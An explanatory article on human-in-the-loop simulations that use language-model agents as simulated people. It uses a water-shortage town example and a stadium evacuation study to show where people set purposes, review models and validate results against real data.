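# Human-in-the-loop simulation with language-model agents

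## What the simulations are and what people do in them

Human-in-the-loop simulation with language-model agents is a way to study how a group of people might act. A computer program simulates a setting, such as a town or a market, and the people in it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes what each simulated person says and does. "Human-in-the-loop" means that the process waits at some point for a real person to supply, change or approve something. People may set the question, correct the simulated behaviour, supply real answers, change events halfway through, or decide what an action achieves. Researchers and officials use such simulations to study evacuations, opinion surveys, markets and international crises.

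The method combines two older ones. Its simulated population comes from agent-based modelling in the social and natural sciences. The term "human-in-the-loop" comes largely from training and engineering simulators, where it had a narrower meaning.

### From written rules to language models

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many actors, called agents, follow rules and their interactions produce the overall pattern. *Agent-based Modelling* (Gallagher and Bryson, 2017) includes the environment in its definition, because agents affect each other through it as well as directly. For example, two households that never meet compete for water if they draw on the same reservoir.

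The standard teaching example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Agents from two groups live on a grid. At each step, an agent moves to a random empty cell if too small a share of its neighbours belongs to its own group. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi et al., 2026) uses a grid of 20 by 20 cells, about four-fifths full, with a threshold of 0.7, so an agent with eight neighbours stays only if at least six are from its own group. Segregated districts can form even though the program has no rule for creating them, and in Schelling's model even a modest preference for similar neighbours may be enough.

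Blando and colleagues then replace one piece of this with a language model. A single agent no longer compares group labels. Instead, the language model gets a description of the neighbours in ordinary words and, for each neighbour, calls one of two functions, which add one to a count of "similar" or "different" neighbours. The happiness rule and the moving rule stay the same.

In a generative agent-based model, language-model agents replace some or all of the hand-written rules. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program sends the language model a prompt (a text with the relevant details) and the agent follows the decision the model returns. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) presents Concordia, a software library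 for building such models. Its design is based on a theory that people choose by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. The agent's prompt includes information for answering all three questions. The agent then states in plain English what it intends to do, and a separate component, the "Game Master", determines the result. For example, if an agent tries to spend more money than it has, the Game Master can refuse the payment.

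Replacing fixed rules with a language model lets an agent read a notice, argue about it with a neighbour and do something that nobody listed in advance. *WhatIf* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring policies, names ambiguous instructions and social relationships as things that fixed rules handle badly. But the modeller can no longer find out why an agent moved by reading the code, as anyone can with Schelling's program. The same prompt can also produce different answers, and small changes in wording may matter.

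Researchers also use language models to help write a simulation's code, which is easy to confuse with using them to make the agents' decisions. *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) separates the two uses. A chatbot may write the code for a simulation whose agents follow fixed rules.

### The cycle, in a town short of water

In an invented town of 1,000 adults, the reservoir is low and the council is about to ask everyone to cut their water use by a fifth for two weeks. Its officers want to know whether to send the notice by text message or on paper.

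A modeller builds one agent for each adult. Each agent has a persona, which is a description of the person the language model is to play. For example, one persona is a 71-year-old retired nurse who lives alone, grows vegetables, owns no mobile phone and has distrusted the council since it closed the library. The modeller also sets the starting conditions, such as the level of the reservoir and who knows whom.

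Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, give a general form for what happens next. In the town, with the notice going out by text, one simulated day looks like this:

1. The program works out what each agent can see. The nurse has no mobile phone, so her prompt does not contain the notice.
2. A scheduler picks the agents that act. It might pick all 1,000 every morning, or only those with fresh news.
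3. For each of these agents the program puts together a prompt from the persona, the agent's memories and the situation, and asks what the agent does. For the nurse the language model might return: "I water the beans, then ring my sister."
4. The program updates the agents' memories.
5. The program updates the world. It turns the watering into litres, takes them out of the reservoir and delivers the phone call, which will turn up in the sister's next prompt.

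Li and Tao write the third step as

$$a_t^i \sim P_i(\cdot \mid o_t^i, m_t^i; \ell_i)$$

Here $a_t^i$ is the action of agent $i$ at time $t$, $o_t^i$ is what the agent observes, and $m_t^i$ is its mental state, meaning its beliefs, preferences and memories. The symbol $\ell_i$ stands for the language model's set-up (its version, prompt template and tools). The sign $\sim$ means that the action is a random draw from the probabilities $P_i$, so the same nurse on the same morning might leave the beans dry in another run. Because the probabilities also depend on $\ell_i$, a new version of the language model can change how the whole town behaves even if every persona stays the same.

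The other steps matter just as much. Li and Tao object to the common shortcut of pasting an announcement into the agents' prompts as background, because it treats every agent as aware of the announcement. In the town, the officers largely want to know whom text messages and paper each reach, and the shortcut would ruin the exercise by making both reach everybody.

A run is one execution of the simulation from its starting conditions to its end, which here means fourteen passes through the cycle. If every agent acts once a day, a run takes 14,000 answers from the language model. The modeller would want several runs, since the answers are sampled anew in each. A fork is a second run that starts from a saved moment of an earlier one with something changed. For example, the modeller might return to the evening of day five and send a second notice. Validation means checking the simulation against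 what is known of the real people or events. The town might use its meter readings from the last drought for this.

### Six points where a person can intervene

Li and Tao's cycle can run from the first day to the last without human intervention. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits LLM-based Human Simulation*, include people in the loop. People define the environment, the rules, the agents' profiles, the data on human behaviour and the criteria for validation, while the language model generates responses and plans. On every pass, experts also assess the agents' actions before the program updates the environment. Their scheme runs from set-up to results, so it leaves out the people who want the simulation in the first place and those who use it afterwards.

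An intervention is any change a person makes to a simulation's design, data, course, rulings or conclusions. The town has six places where a person can intervene.

1. **The purpose.** The officers and the modeller settle what the simulation has to answer, including whether they are exploring what could go wrong or predicting how many litres the town will save. They can also decide that ringing fifty residents would do the job better.
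2. **The design of the agents.** A water engineer reads the personas and the rules and finds that half the tenants have gardens they do not have in life, or that the agents react to a price which their landlords pay.
3. **The human data.** Real residents say whether they would stop watering. The modeller can write their answers into the personas, or keep them apart and use them to correct the simulated totals, which is called statistical calibration.
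4. **The run.** Someone pauses the simulation on day five, adds a heatwave, deletes a rumour that makes no sense, or takes over one of the agents.
5. **The ruling on outcomes.** An agent announces that it and three neighbours will mend the leaking pipe in the park. Do they manage it? Code can settle this, or a language model acting as Game Master, or a person. In wargames the job is called adjudication.
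6. **The decision taken afterwards.** The officer responsible sends the texts, prints the leaflets, does both, or puts the results aside.

These points vary widely in how much of the simulation they affect. A mistake in the garden at the second point affects every day of every run, whereas a ruling on the pipe changes one event and whatever follows from it.

### The older meaning: a person at the controls

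Human-in-the-loop simulation long predates language models. The US Department of Defense's glossary of modelling and simulation (DoD, 1998) defines it as a model that requires human interaction. A familiar example is the flight simulator, which cannot work without a person operating it. The glossary also classifies simulations by whether the people are real and whether the equipment is real, a division that military trainers still use.

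| | Real systems | Simulated systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Real people** | Live simulation: crews drive their own tanks in an exercise | Virtual simulation: a pilot flies a flight simulator |
| **Simulated people** | No category; the glossary gives "smart vehicles" as an example | Constructive simulation: a program moves units and works out the losses |

The term "human-in-the-loop" applies mainly to virtual simulations, in which a person exercises motor skills, decisions or communication. In a constructive simulation, real people may give inputs, but by definition they have no part in determining the outcomes. Sandia National Laboratories' *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)* describes systems that combine live, virtual and constructive simulations in the same scenario.

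DoD itself calls the division problematic because human participation varies by degree, as in the water-shortage town. Without human intervention, the town is a constructive simulation. Once the engineer rules on the leaking pipe, a real person is determining an outcome and the definition no longer fits. If the owner of the garden centre plays herself, part of the simulation is virtual. Concordia fills the table's empty cell, simulated people using real software, because its Game Master can pass agents' actions to real apps and services.

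### Two other things called human-in-the-loop

In machine learning, "human-in-the-loop" usually means that people help build a model by labeling examples or correcting its outputs, which the model then learns from. This doesn't have to involve a simulation. For example, a council clerk might sort 500 residents' messages into complaints and questions so that a program can learn to sort the rest.

"Human in the loop" can also mean that a person must approve an AI agent's actions. An agent that works on someone's behalf drafts an email or prepares a payment, then waits for approval. It acts in the world rather than simulating a person, so if the clerk approves a text message it has drafted, the message goes to 1,000 real phones. When the clerk changes a message inside the simulation, residents receive nothing, and the change affects the town only later, through the officer who reads the results.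 Approving every step of a simulation therefore doesn't safeguard the real decision, which also needs a person to review it.

### Who the people are

*Carbon and Silicon, Coexist or Compete?* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) surveys 97 works on how people interact with agent-based simulations, including older rule-based ones. It classifies each interaction by its goal, its timing (before, during or after the simulation), the component it involves, the means used and the person's role. It describes the roles in terms borrowed from theatre.

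| Role | What the person does | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Scriptwriter | Sets the objectives, agents, environment and starting conditions | Writes the personas and the notice |
| Director | Starts, pauses and restarts the simulation, guides agents, changes conditions | Adds the heatwave on day five |
| Actor | Joins in as one of the agents | Plays the owner of the garden centre |
| Prototype | Serves as the pattern for an agent without taking part | Gives the survey answers behind a persona |
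| Observer | Watches without intervening and analyses what happened | Plots litres per day |

The actor's role is older than language models. In *Agent-Based Participatory Simulations*, Guyot and Honiden (2006) used the title phrase for simulations in which human participants control some of the agents.

The theatre roles are useful for describing an activity, and one person can take several of them in an afternoon. They are less useful for working out who is responsible for what. Lin and colleagues use "users" to mean researchers who run simulations for their own studies, so the council officer has no role, and none of the five roles includes the duty to act on the results. To work out responsibility, it helps to group people by their relation to the simulation.

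The modeller builds and runs the simulation. The domain expert knows the setting, as the water engineer does, but may have no programming experience. The participant controls an agent or plays a role in the simulation. Here the term also includes anyone who supplies answers for the simulation to use. The decision maker has the authority to act on the results and is responsible for the consequences. In a small project the modeller may also be the domain expert, and a university study may have no decision maker.

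Another group is the people the simulation represents, here the town's 1,000 adults. Some of them may also be participants, because they answered the survey or came in to play an agent. Most will not be consulted or told about the simulation. If the retired nurse has a real counterpart, she is represented by a few lines that somebody else wrote, and whether she gets the notice will depend on the route the officer chooses.

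## Deciding what the simulation is for

A modeller could take the town officers' question about texts and paper as a request for an estimate of the litres each would save, a list of things that might go wrong, or an explanation of why people ignore notices. Each requires a different simulation and different work from people. A trustworthy estimate of litres requires survey answers or meter readings from real residents, however good the personas are. A list of things that might go wrong needs no survey, but somebody who knows the town has to read the strange runs and judge which could happen. The officers therefore have to settle the purpose before the modeller writes any personas.

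### One stand-in for the world, or many plausible models

In consolidative modelling, the modeller puts everything known about a system into one model and uses it as a substitute for the system. In exploratory modelling, the modeller accepts that many different models fit the facts and compares their results. Steven Bankes of RAND, a US policy research institute, drew this distinction in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). His longer note, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), explains when each approach makes sense. Some very large models, such as the programs engineers use as digital wind tunnels, work very well because engineers can compare the output with experiments. Military planners can't run experiments to find out which model of a third world war is right.

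Bankes tells a cautionary tale about planners who try anyway. The Joint Chiefs of Staff order the best combat simulation ever built, and experts put in every detail that might matter. The program grows to several million lines, with hundreds of thousands of inputs, and the staff can run only a few cases. Then someone finds that a small change to one input changes the outcome of the battle. Eventually the project collapses and work starts on its successor. Bankes argues that when people can't test a model's predictions, they judge it by how complete it looks, so they keep adding detail that gives only an illusion of realism. The nurse's vegetable garden and her grudge about the library are details of this kind, and a language model can produce thousands of them.

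In exploration, by contrast, each run is an experiment on the model, and the main result is how the outcome changes with the assumptions. Suppose the officers don't know how many people read council leaflets, how often neighbours pass on news, or how much residents distrust the council. The modeller picks a low, a middle and a high value for each, which makes 27 versions of the town, and tries paper and text notices in all of them. If paper does better in every version, the officers can choose it without knowing which version is right. If texts do better only where neighbours often pass on news, the officers know to find out next how often that happens.

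Nobody can try every plausible model, so Bankes suggests searching for the cases that would settle a choice. The modeller might look for the worst outcome of each option, or give one option every advantage and see whether it still loses. The officers end up with an argument that includes some runs as steps, and people have to check it. According to Bankes's *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994), they should check which models the researchers considered, how the researchers picked cases from them, and the logic that connects the runs to the conclusion.

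*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. They include explaining something, deciding what data to collect, finding the plausible range of outcomes, training practitioners and disciplining a policy debate. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes but doesn't let anyone predict the next one. Epstein also points out that anyone who imagines how an epidemic would spread is already using a model with hidden assumptions. Writing the model down lets other people change the assumptions and see what follows. This advantage is smaller with language-model agents, because nobody can read all their assumptions in the code.

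Modellers can also use Epstein's list as an excuse. If their numbers turn out wrong, they can always say that the simulation was only meant to start a discussion. That excuse is much harder to make if the officers wrote down the purpose before the first run.

### Does asking questions make people worse explorers?

Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, argues that language models have pushed users away from exploration without anyone deciding that they should. Someone using a traditional version of Schelling's segregation model can move a slider, run a batch of simulations and see at which thresholds segregated districts form. Chen thinks that the prompts and prose answers inside a generative agent-based model have also shaped how people use the whole simulation. An official describes a policy, reads a story about what happened, decides whether it sounds right, and types in another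 policy. Users become consumers of answers instead of explorers, judging each answer on its own and never seeing which conditions matter, because that takes systematic comparison.

Chen claims that better accuracy alone can't earn trust in a simulation, because in many policy problems people disagree about what the problem is and nobody can know the right answer beforehand. Officials who treat the simulation as a way to predict the future will ask whether it is accurate, and they have no way to find out. Chen would have them ask instead whether the simulation brought up something they hadn't considered, and whether changing the conditions made a meaningful difference.

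The argument is plausible, but Chen's workshop position paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't compare officials who type questions with officials who move sliders. Chen cites a study by Stadler and colleagues in which people who asked a language model questions reasoned less deeply, even when its answers were accurate. Chen calls this indirect support, which is fair because those people weren't using a simulation.

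The weakest step in the argument is the one from the agents to the official. The officer in the town never sees the prompt about the nurse's beans. She might see a chart of litres per day with a slider beside it, if the modeller built one. Chen accepts that users can still explore and that modellers may never have got into the habit of treating a simulation as an oracle, so the argument is about the screens that officials get.

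Chen's claim about accuracy also needs to be limited to questions that a record of past forecasts can't settle. Meters will show within a fortnight how much water the town saved, so officers can check a forecast against them. If a simulation had correctly forecast the savings from the last several notices, the officers would have a good reason to trust it about a similar one, whatever its screen looked like.

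Chen concedes that exploration can produce false confidence. If the officer tries forty scenarios and paper wins in all of them, she'll feel sure. But all forty used the same language model, with the same assumptions about how old people treat letters from the council, and Bankes's method needs models that really differ. Chen also notes that language models favour likely text, which is a handicap when searching for unlikely events.

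Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues (2026), who edit a journal about the study of the future, raise a broader objection in *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures*. They argue that surprises come from what modellers don't know and therefore don't represent, so naive modelling can leave people more open to surprise than before. They recommend combining models with other methods and listening to people unfamiliar with the language of modelling. For the town, this means the search for overlooked risks should include someone like the nurse.

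### Too detailed to explain, too artificial to stand for people

Realistic agents may be a poor choice even when the purpose is clear. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, make the case with a thought experiment about the Bass model, a classic account of how a new product spreads:

$$f(t) = [p + q\,F(t)]\,[1 - F(t)]$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of people who already have the product, and $f(t)$ is the share who adopt it in the next step, often a year. $p$ measures the influence of advertising and $q$ measures the influence of other people. If $p = 0.01$, $q = 0.15$ and a fifth of people already own the product, another 3.2% of all people adopt it in the next step. Anyone can raise $q$ and see that the curve gets steeper.

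Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with 100 language-model agents, among them an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. Each step lasts a year but a conversation lasts minutes, so one conversation has to represent a year of changing opinions. Without instructions, the agents may talk about the weather, but if the modeller tells them to stick to the product, the modeller is partly staging their decisions. A rule such as "adopt after six advertisements" would solve the problem but make the conversations pointless. Stony also has to stay in character for decades while changing as a real person would. The simulation produces transcripts and a curve, but if the curve is too steep, the modeller has no $q$ to lower. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such agents are too detailed to serve as an abstraction and too artificial to serve as an explanation. Tang and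 Törnberg (2026) reach much the same view in *Beyond Black-Box Agents*, arguing that the models are too complex to explain a mechanism neatly and have too little grounding in data to represent real people.

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the strong version of this claim, as it found that a sentence can serve the same purpose as $q$. The researchers added one rule to every agent's profile, such as a preference for integrated neighbourhoods, and compared each run with a matching run without the rule. They tested 23 rules in four simulated settings, and 12 had a clear effect in the direction they had predicted.

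But it is hard to control agents' behavior predictably with written instructions. Of 26 wordings of a rule about disliking unequal outcomes, half pushed the result in one direction and half in the other. In another setting, Liu and colleagues told the agents, "You tend to do what the people around you were doing." Average contributions to a shared fund rose by 1.76 credits, from a baseline of 5.93. Checking the order of events in the logs revealed that contributions were already higher in the first round, before any agent had seen what the others gave, so the initial rise could not have come from generosity spreading between agents, as the average might suggest.

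A persona's layout can affect results as much as its wording. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Changing the persona's format but not its content moved the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and by 1 point in another model.

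Liu and colleagues show that language-model agents can help researchers sort candidate explanations, which still need testing on human data, so Zeng and colleagues go too far if they mean that such agents can't help explain anything. Sorting explanations this way takes a lot of work, and a believable transcript is no substitute for it. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, cite a review in which 22 of 35 studies relied mainly on believability to validate their simulations. They accept this for brainstorming, but argue that anyone who uses a simulation to test an untried policy is assuming that it produces its results for the right reasons.

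### When to leave the language model out

Simple rules are the better choice when a few of them can describe the behaviour and nothing depends on what people say to each other. They also take less computation to explore. Trying both notices in 27 versions of the town, with ten runs of each, would take about 7.5 million answers from a language model, while a program with fixed rules could do it on a laptop.

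Tang and Törnberg propose a compromise in which the language model drafts the rules before the simulation starts and a researcher edits or rejects them. In their test on segregation, the program produced the familiar clusters. This is weak evidence, as they admit, because the language model's training data probably included descriptions of Schelling's model. The drafted rule also made agents more content to stay when neighboring cells were empty, whereas in Schelling's model empty cells are just places to move to. Tang and Törnberg present the addition as making a hidden assumption visible, but it looks more like a different assumption about what people want. Either way, a reader can find it in one line of the rule and remove it, which is the best argument for their approach.

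Sometimes the officers don't need a simulation. The choice between text and paper depends largely on how many households have no mobile phone, which the officers can check from a list. The council could also run a trial by texting one district, leafleting a similar one and comparing their meter readings. A simulation is more useful when a trial would be dangerous, slow or unfair to the people in it, or when the event is too rare to wait for.

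### One question, worded four ways

The table lists four common purposes. For each one, a project needs the human input in the second column to support the claim in the third.

| Purpose | Human input required | Claim the result can support | Sign of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a mechanism | A researcher states the mechanism and the expected order of events in advance, then checks the logs for both | This behaviour is enough to produce the pattern in the simulated world | The evidence is a convincing transcript, and nobody tried a rival explanation |
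| Finding overlooked risks | People who know the setting, some from outside the project, choose what to vary and judge which bad outcomes could happen | This could happen and is worth checking | Someone reports the share of bad runs as a probability, or treats a clean set of runs as an all-clear |
| Training people | Trainees make the decisions; an instructor sets the aims and discusses the results with them | These people practised this task and performed in this way | Someone quotes the simulated residents' behaviour as a forecast |
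| Estimating a quantity | Real people from the population supply answers or measurements of the same quantity | The value probably lies in this range, for this population | The range reflects only the differences between runs |

The officers could put their question in any of these ways.

**"Why might paper work better than a text?"** Perhaps a leaflet stays on the fridge, where the whole household sees it. The modeller simulates the town with and without this sharing, and agents that follow simple rules will probably be enough. If paper works better only when households share the leaflet, sharing is a possible explanation, but the officers still don't know whether real households do it.

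**"What could go wrong if we only send texts?"** In one run, a resident mistakes the text for a scam and warns the whole street. That one run is reason enough to call the water company and ask whether this has ever happened. Even if it happens in 3 runs out of 10, the officers shouldn't tell the council that the risk is 30%.

**"Can our staff deal with the people who ring up about it?"** Language-model agents are most useful for this question. Zeng and colleagues, despite their doubts, recommend them for role play, where the conversation happens in real time and the wording matters. Call handlers practise with simulated residents who are angry or confused. The simulation needs the staff because its purpose is to give them practice, and it needs an instructor to notice if the simulated callers calm down more easily than real ones.

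Answering **"How many more litres would paper save?"** requires data from real residents, to correct the simulated answers or at least measure their error. Ye and colleagues would also require the strictest checks for this question, because people may take a simulated policy effect for a reliable prediction. The officers may well start by asking what could go wrong, then ask for litres a week later because the simulation is already running. The modeller then has to collect the residents' answers, because none of the earlier runs contain them.

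## Checking the simulation with people who know the setting

Once a first version of the town is running, the modeller can show it to the water engineer and ask whether it looks right. Her objections will probably improve it, but her approval is weaker evidence than the modeller would like. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) supports both points. From May 2024 to August 2025, the researchers built an evacuation simulation with the emergency preparedness team at their own university, Carnegie Mellon, and recorded the officials' objections at each stage.

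### Five versions in sixteen months

The researchers worked mainly with five officials: a senior director for disaster recovery, another for the university's reputation, the director for social media and two emergency specialists. In early interviews, officials worried that students would misread emergency announcements and spread their mistakes online. The first version of the simulation therefore had 100 language-model agents playing students. Each received a lockdown announcement, interpreted it according to its persona and could post its own version, which reached a random 70% of the agents.

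The officials agreed that the problem mattered but saw little use in the simulation, because they had nothing to compare it with. In past emergencies, some important conversations had probably taken place in private channels or among people overseas. The researchers and officials looked together for an event they could watch, and chose the graduation ceremony. The ceremony fills the football stadium every year, and the team has to be ready to evacuate it.

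The second version put 500 students in a simplified stadium, where they heard an evacuation announcement, exchanged messages and picked exits. Three of the officials reviewed it in early April 2025 and said it lacked a realistic number of people, the aisles and bottlenecks, people with disabilities, the volunteer coordinators who direct the crowd, and the wording of real announcements. The third version had 3,000 agents and began to address all of these gaps. Some agents moved more slowly than others, and all of them slowed down in a dense crowd.

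In late April the same three officials liked the simulation. They stopped questioning its validity and began planning with it. One noticed that jams formed well before the exits, at points where students heading for distant gates ran into each other, and used this to work out where volunteers should stand. The team then included recorded runs in the volunteers' training for that year's ceremony.

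In May the researchers watched the ceremony alongside the officials and filmed the crowd leaving. More than half of the crowd were the graduates' relatives and friends, and the simulation had included none of them. Many students went to find their families instead of heading for an exit, and the worst congestion formed near the family seats. Three officials responsible for safety at the event had accepted the simulation despite this omission and had trained volunteers with it.

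Li and colleagues also report that an official pointed out the missing families after seeing a version with only students. They don't make clear whether this happened before or after the ceremony. Nobody had mentioned families when the researchers first asked what the simulation needed.

The fourth version had nearly 13,000 agents, about the number of people at the real event. Of its 2,928 students, 2,000 brought between one and eight relatives or friends. Members of a group exchanged messages, agreed where to meet and left together. In June the three officials judged that the simulated crowd left the stadium much as the real one does when nothing is wrong. One said it "mirrored the 20 minutes" the real exit had taken.

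The researchers then used this model to compare emergency plans, and they count this step as the fifth version. They simulated severe weather and a bomb threat, and measured how long 80% of the agents took to get out. Moving the coordinators made little difference. Opening an unused exit at the northwest corner cut the time by 23.0% in the severe-weather scenario. An official suggested a gate behind the stage instead, but it did worse in the simulation and the team dropped the idea.

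Three proposals came out of this in August 2025. The team adopted two of them, which were to train coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is in one place, and to use different procedures for different kinds of emergency. The university had not yet adopted the third, the northwest exit, which was the proposal supported by the impressive number. It went to a formal feasibility review because it would change the stadium. The study did not test whether the two adopted proposals make anyone safer, so their adoption does not show that they work.

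### Getting experts to say what they know

Li and colleagues give five mechanisms to explain the officials' growing interest. In one, which they call the "validation filter", officials took a simulation seriously only when they could check some of it against their own experience, an observation or a record. The first version failed this test even though its subject was important. A modeller should therefore start with a scenario that people can easily check. In the town, this might be an ordinary dry fortnight with no notice, because the water company has meter readings for many such fortnights.

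The "fix-it response" is the most useful of the five for anyone planning a review. Experts often can't list what matters in their setting, but they notice when it's missing. When one official saw all the agents walking at the same speed, she immediately asked about people who need a ramp. After a colleague brought up families, she added that relatives would arrange to meet at a landmark, such as the goalpost. Li and colleagues recommend asking "what's missing here?" rather than "is this correct?" An official can answer the second question with just a yes, as three in effect did during the study in April.

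The same would happen in the town. The engineer may not think to mention that the water company lowers the pressure at night until she sees agents filling their baths at three in the morning.

This kind of review has no natural end, because an expert can always find another missing detail. It could easily produce an overgrown model like the combat model in Bankes's cautionary tale. Li and colleagues found criticism useful when they could turn it into a specific change to the model and link it to a decision the officials could take. By that test, the night-time pressure belongs in the simulated town only if it could affect the choice between text and paper.

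Many of the corrections concerned the stadium and the event rather than the agents' reasoning. Li and colleagues call this mechanism "the details matter". They first concentrated on the agents and found that fluent agents in a setting with little detail did some harm, because their believable behaviour made it hard for officials to see what they couldn't learn from the simulation.

The officials' requirements and the simulation also developed together. For example, seeing a weather evacuation made one official think of bomb threats, which led to new scenarios. The officials also corrected the researchers' idea of what the simulation could help with. One explained that the university's policy is to protect life and never changes, so the simulation could only help with procedures. It helped most with procedures the team controlled. In a bomb threat, the local police take command, and the team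 can't rewrite the police's plans.

Li and colleagues expect the approach to suit settings with a routine people can observe, changes the officials have the power to make, and results they can discuss in practical terms. Their examples are transit disruptions and hospital beds. They are less hopeful about national security and online misinformation, where there is often no normal day to compare with.

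### From a calm exit to an emergency

The remaining mechanism is the "trust bootstrap". After the officials accepted the simulation of a calm exit, they were willing to use simulations of emergencies, which they could not check. This is a believable account of how their trust grew, but Li and colleagues' recommendation to build trust this way is harder to justify.

The argument for checking the simulation against a calm day is that much of the stadium stays the same in an emergency such as a storm. The aisles are the same width, and a gate lets through about as many people. If the simulation gets these right on a calm day, stadium officials have some reason to rely on that part of it in an emergency. But people move for different reasons in an emergency, and the language model generates those reasons.

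In this simulation, every agent's prompt lists all the exits in order of distance, so every agent knows about all of them. That does little harm after a ceremony, when someone who doesn't know the way can follow the crowd, but it could decide the result in an emergency. In *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated a moving threat in a public plaza. Agents who knew of a usable exit escaped in 89.5% of cases, and the others in 1.05%. Those people were simulated too, so the percentages may be far off for a real crowd, but they show how much can depend on an assumption that a calm departure barely tests. The 23.0% improvement presumably comes from simulating a crowd that learns about the new exit straight away.

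The result about coordinators has a similar weakness. The researchers set a 50% chance that an agent, along with the rest of its group, will reconsider its exit when it passes close to a coordinator who recommends a different one. If frightened people followed instructions nine times out of ten, the coordinators' positions might matter much more. Watching a calm ceremony can't settle this, because few people there need to be told where to go.

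Officials later caught a failure of this kind in *WhatIf*, a tool built around the same ceremony, when its agents gathered in orderly groups during a shooting. There is usually little data to check such behaviour against. According to *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026), existing evacuation data cover overall movements and surveys taken afterwards, but not the decisions people made step by step. Its researchers plan to compare their agents with documented departure times, and to put them through the same junctions that human participants faced in an earlier experiment. These comparisons are a better reason to trust a simulation than seeing its agents leave calmly, because they test the choices that affect how an emergency turns out.

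Some direct evidence also suggests that simulations can become less accurate in unfamiliar conditions. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that simulated changes of opinion became steadily less faithful as the agents' initial views moved away from a human starting point. The experiments were about opinions, so they can't show how much accuracy an evacuation model would lose.

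#### Two errors that cancelled out

Even the match on the calm exit needs a closer look, because the officials judged it from experience and the total time. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, rebuilt the simulator with 12,278 agents and compared it with video of the 2025 and 2026 ceremonies. For one well-filmed part of the stadium, they measured the number of people at each moment, their positions, and the direction they walked.

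The researchers started with a conventional crowd model, in which each agent waits in its seat for a while and then walks to the nearest exit. They then let a language model choose the destinations and compared the two versions under 16 matching settings for things like walking speed. The language model improved the walking directions in 15 of them, but it made the number of people less accurate in 15 and their locations less accurate in 12.

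Replays of the runs showed that the conventional model had sent everyone to the nearest exits, where they got stuck. Real people also stay in the stadium for a while, but to meet their families and take photographs. The simulation left out these delays, and the false jams had partly made up for them. When the language model spread people over more exits, the jams shrank and the area emptied even faster than with the conventional model.

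Zhao and colleagues then let families agree on a place, gather there and linger. This reduced the typical error in the number of people by 276 from the previous version. The new model also beat the conventional one on all three measures in most of the matching settings, although it lost some of the improvement in walking direction.

Errors that cancel out on a calm day may not cancel out during a bomb threat. People would stop posing for photographs, but the false jams would remain in the simulation. A model could predict the calm exit time to the minute and still be badly wrong about the evacuation. The rebuilt simulator differs from the one the officials saw, so this doesn't prove that their 20-minute match was a coincidence, but a match on a single total can't rule that out.

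The new comparison is also limited because the researchers ran each language-model version only once per setting and improved the model by looking at the same ceremonies they tested it on. They plan to test the final version on the 2027 ceremony.

The northwest exit may still be a good idea, because it is close to one of the worst areas of congestion. The university could learn a lot by opening it after an ordinary ceremony and timing a real crowd, though that wouldn't show how people behave when they are afraid.

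### How other studies check their simulations

The Carnegie Mellon team did more checking than many. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies that aimed to reproduce human social behaviour with several interacting language-model agents. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective checks, and 15 of those 22 used no other kind. The table gives the review's count for each kind of check. The main checks add up to more than 35 because some studies had more than one.

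| Check | Main check | Additional check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement by experts, paid raters or a language model | 12 | 2 | Believable behaviour may be inaccurate |
| Resemblance to a well-known social pattern | 14 | 6 | The language model's training data may describe the pattern |
| Comparison with human data | 12 | 4 | The data may have little to do with the simulation's purpose |
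| Comparison with another model | 2 | 5 | Nobody may have validated the other model |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 | A model can be consistently wrong |

One person did all the classifying, so a few studies might belong in other rows. The search dates from March 2025, and the field has grown a lot since then. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) counted 4,200 Google Scholar results for "LLM social simulation" from the first three months of 2026, and argues that the field is growing too fast for its validation standards to keep up.

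#### Why an expert's approval is weak evidence

Language models are very good at producing text that sounds right, so asking whether the output sounds right tests what they do best. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how some researchers treat people's inability to tell simulated answers from real ones as evidence of validity. Larooij and Törnberg point out that untrained people are bad at spotting machine-written text, while computer analysis finds clear differences, such as language models writing longer and more polite messages than people do. Using a language model as the judge is worse, because it may favour its own output.

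Experts in the subject may do better, but their verdict depends on which experts the researchers ask. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), three legal evaluators compared simulated witness testimony with real testimony without knowing which was which. One evaluator, who had an engineering background and knew the typical patterns of machine-written text, reached different judgements from the others. The water engineer, despite her expertise, may not recognise a language model's typical mistakes.

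Experts also tend to see only a few examples, which can't show whether the agents vary as much as people do. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 studies and found that most compared averages. Fewer checked variation, and those that did usually found less of it than among people. A simulated evacuation could therefore have too few people who are very slow or refuse to leave. The 80% measure wouldn't reveal this, because it ignores the last fifth of the crowd.

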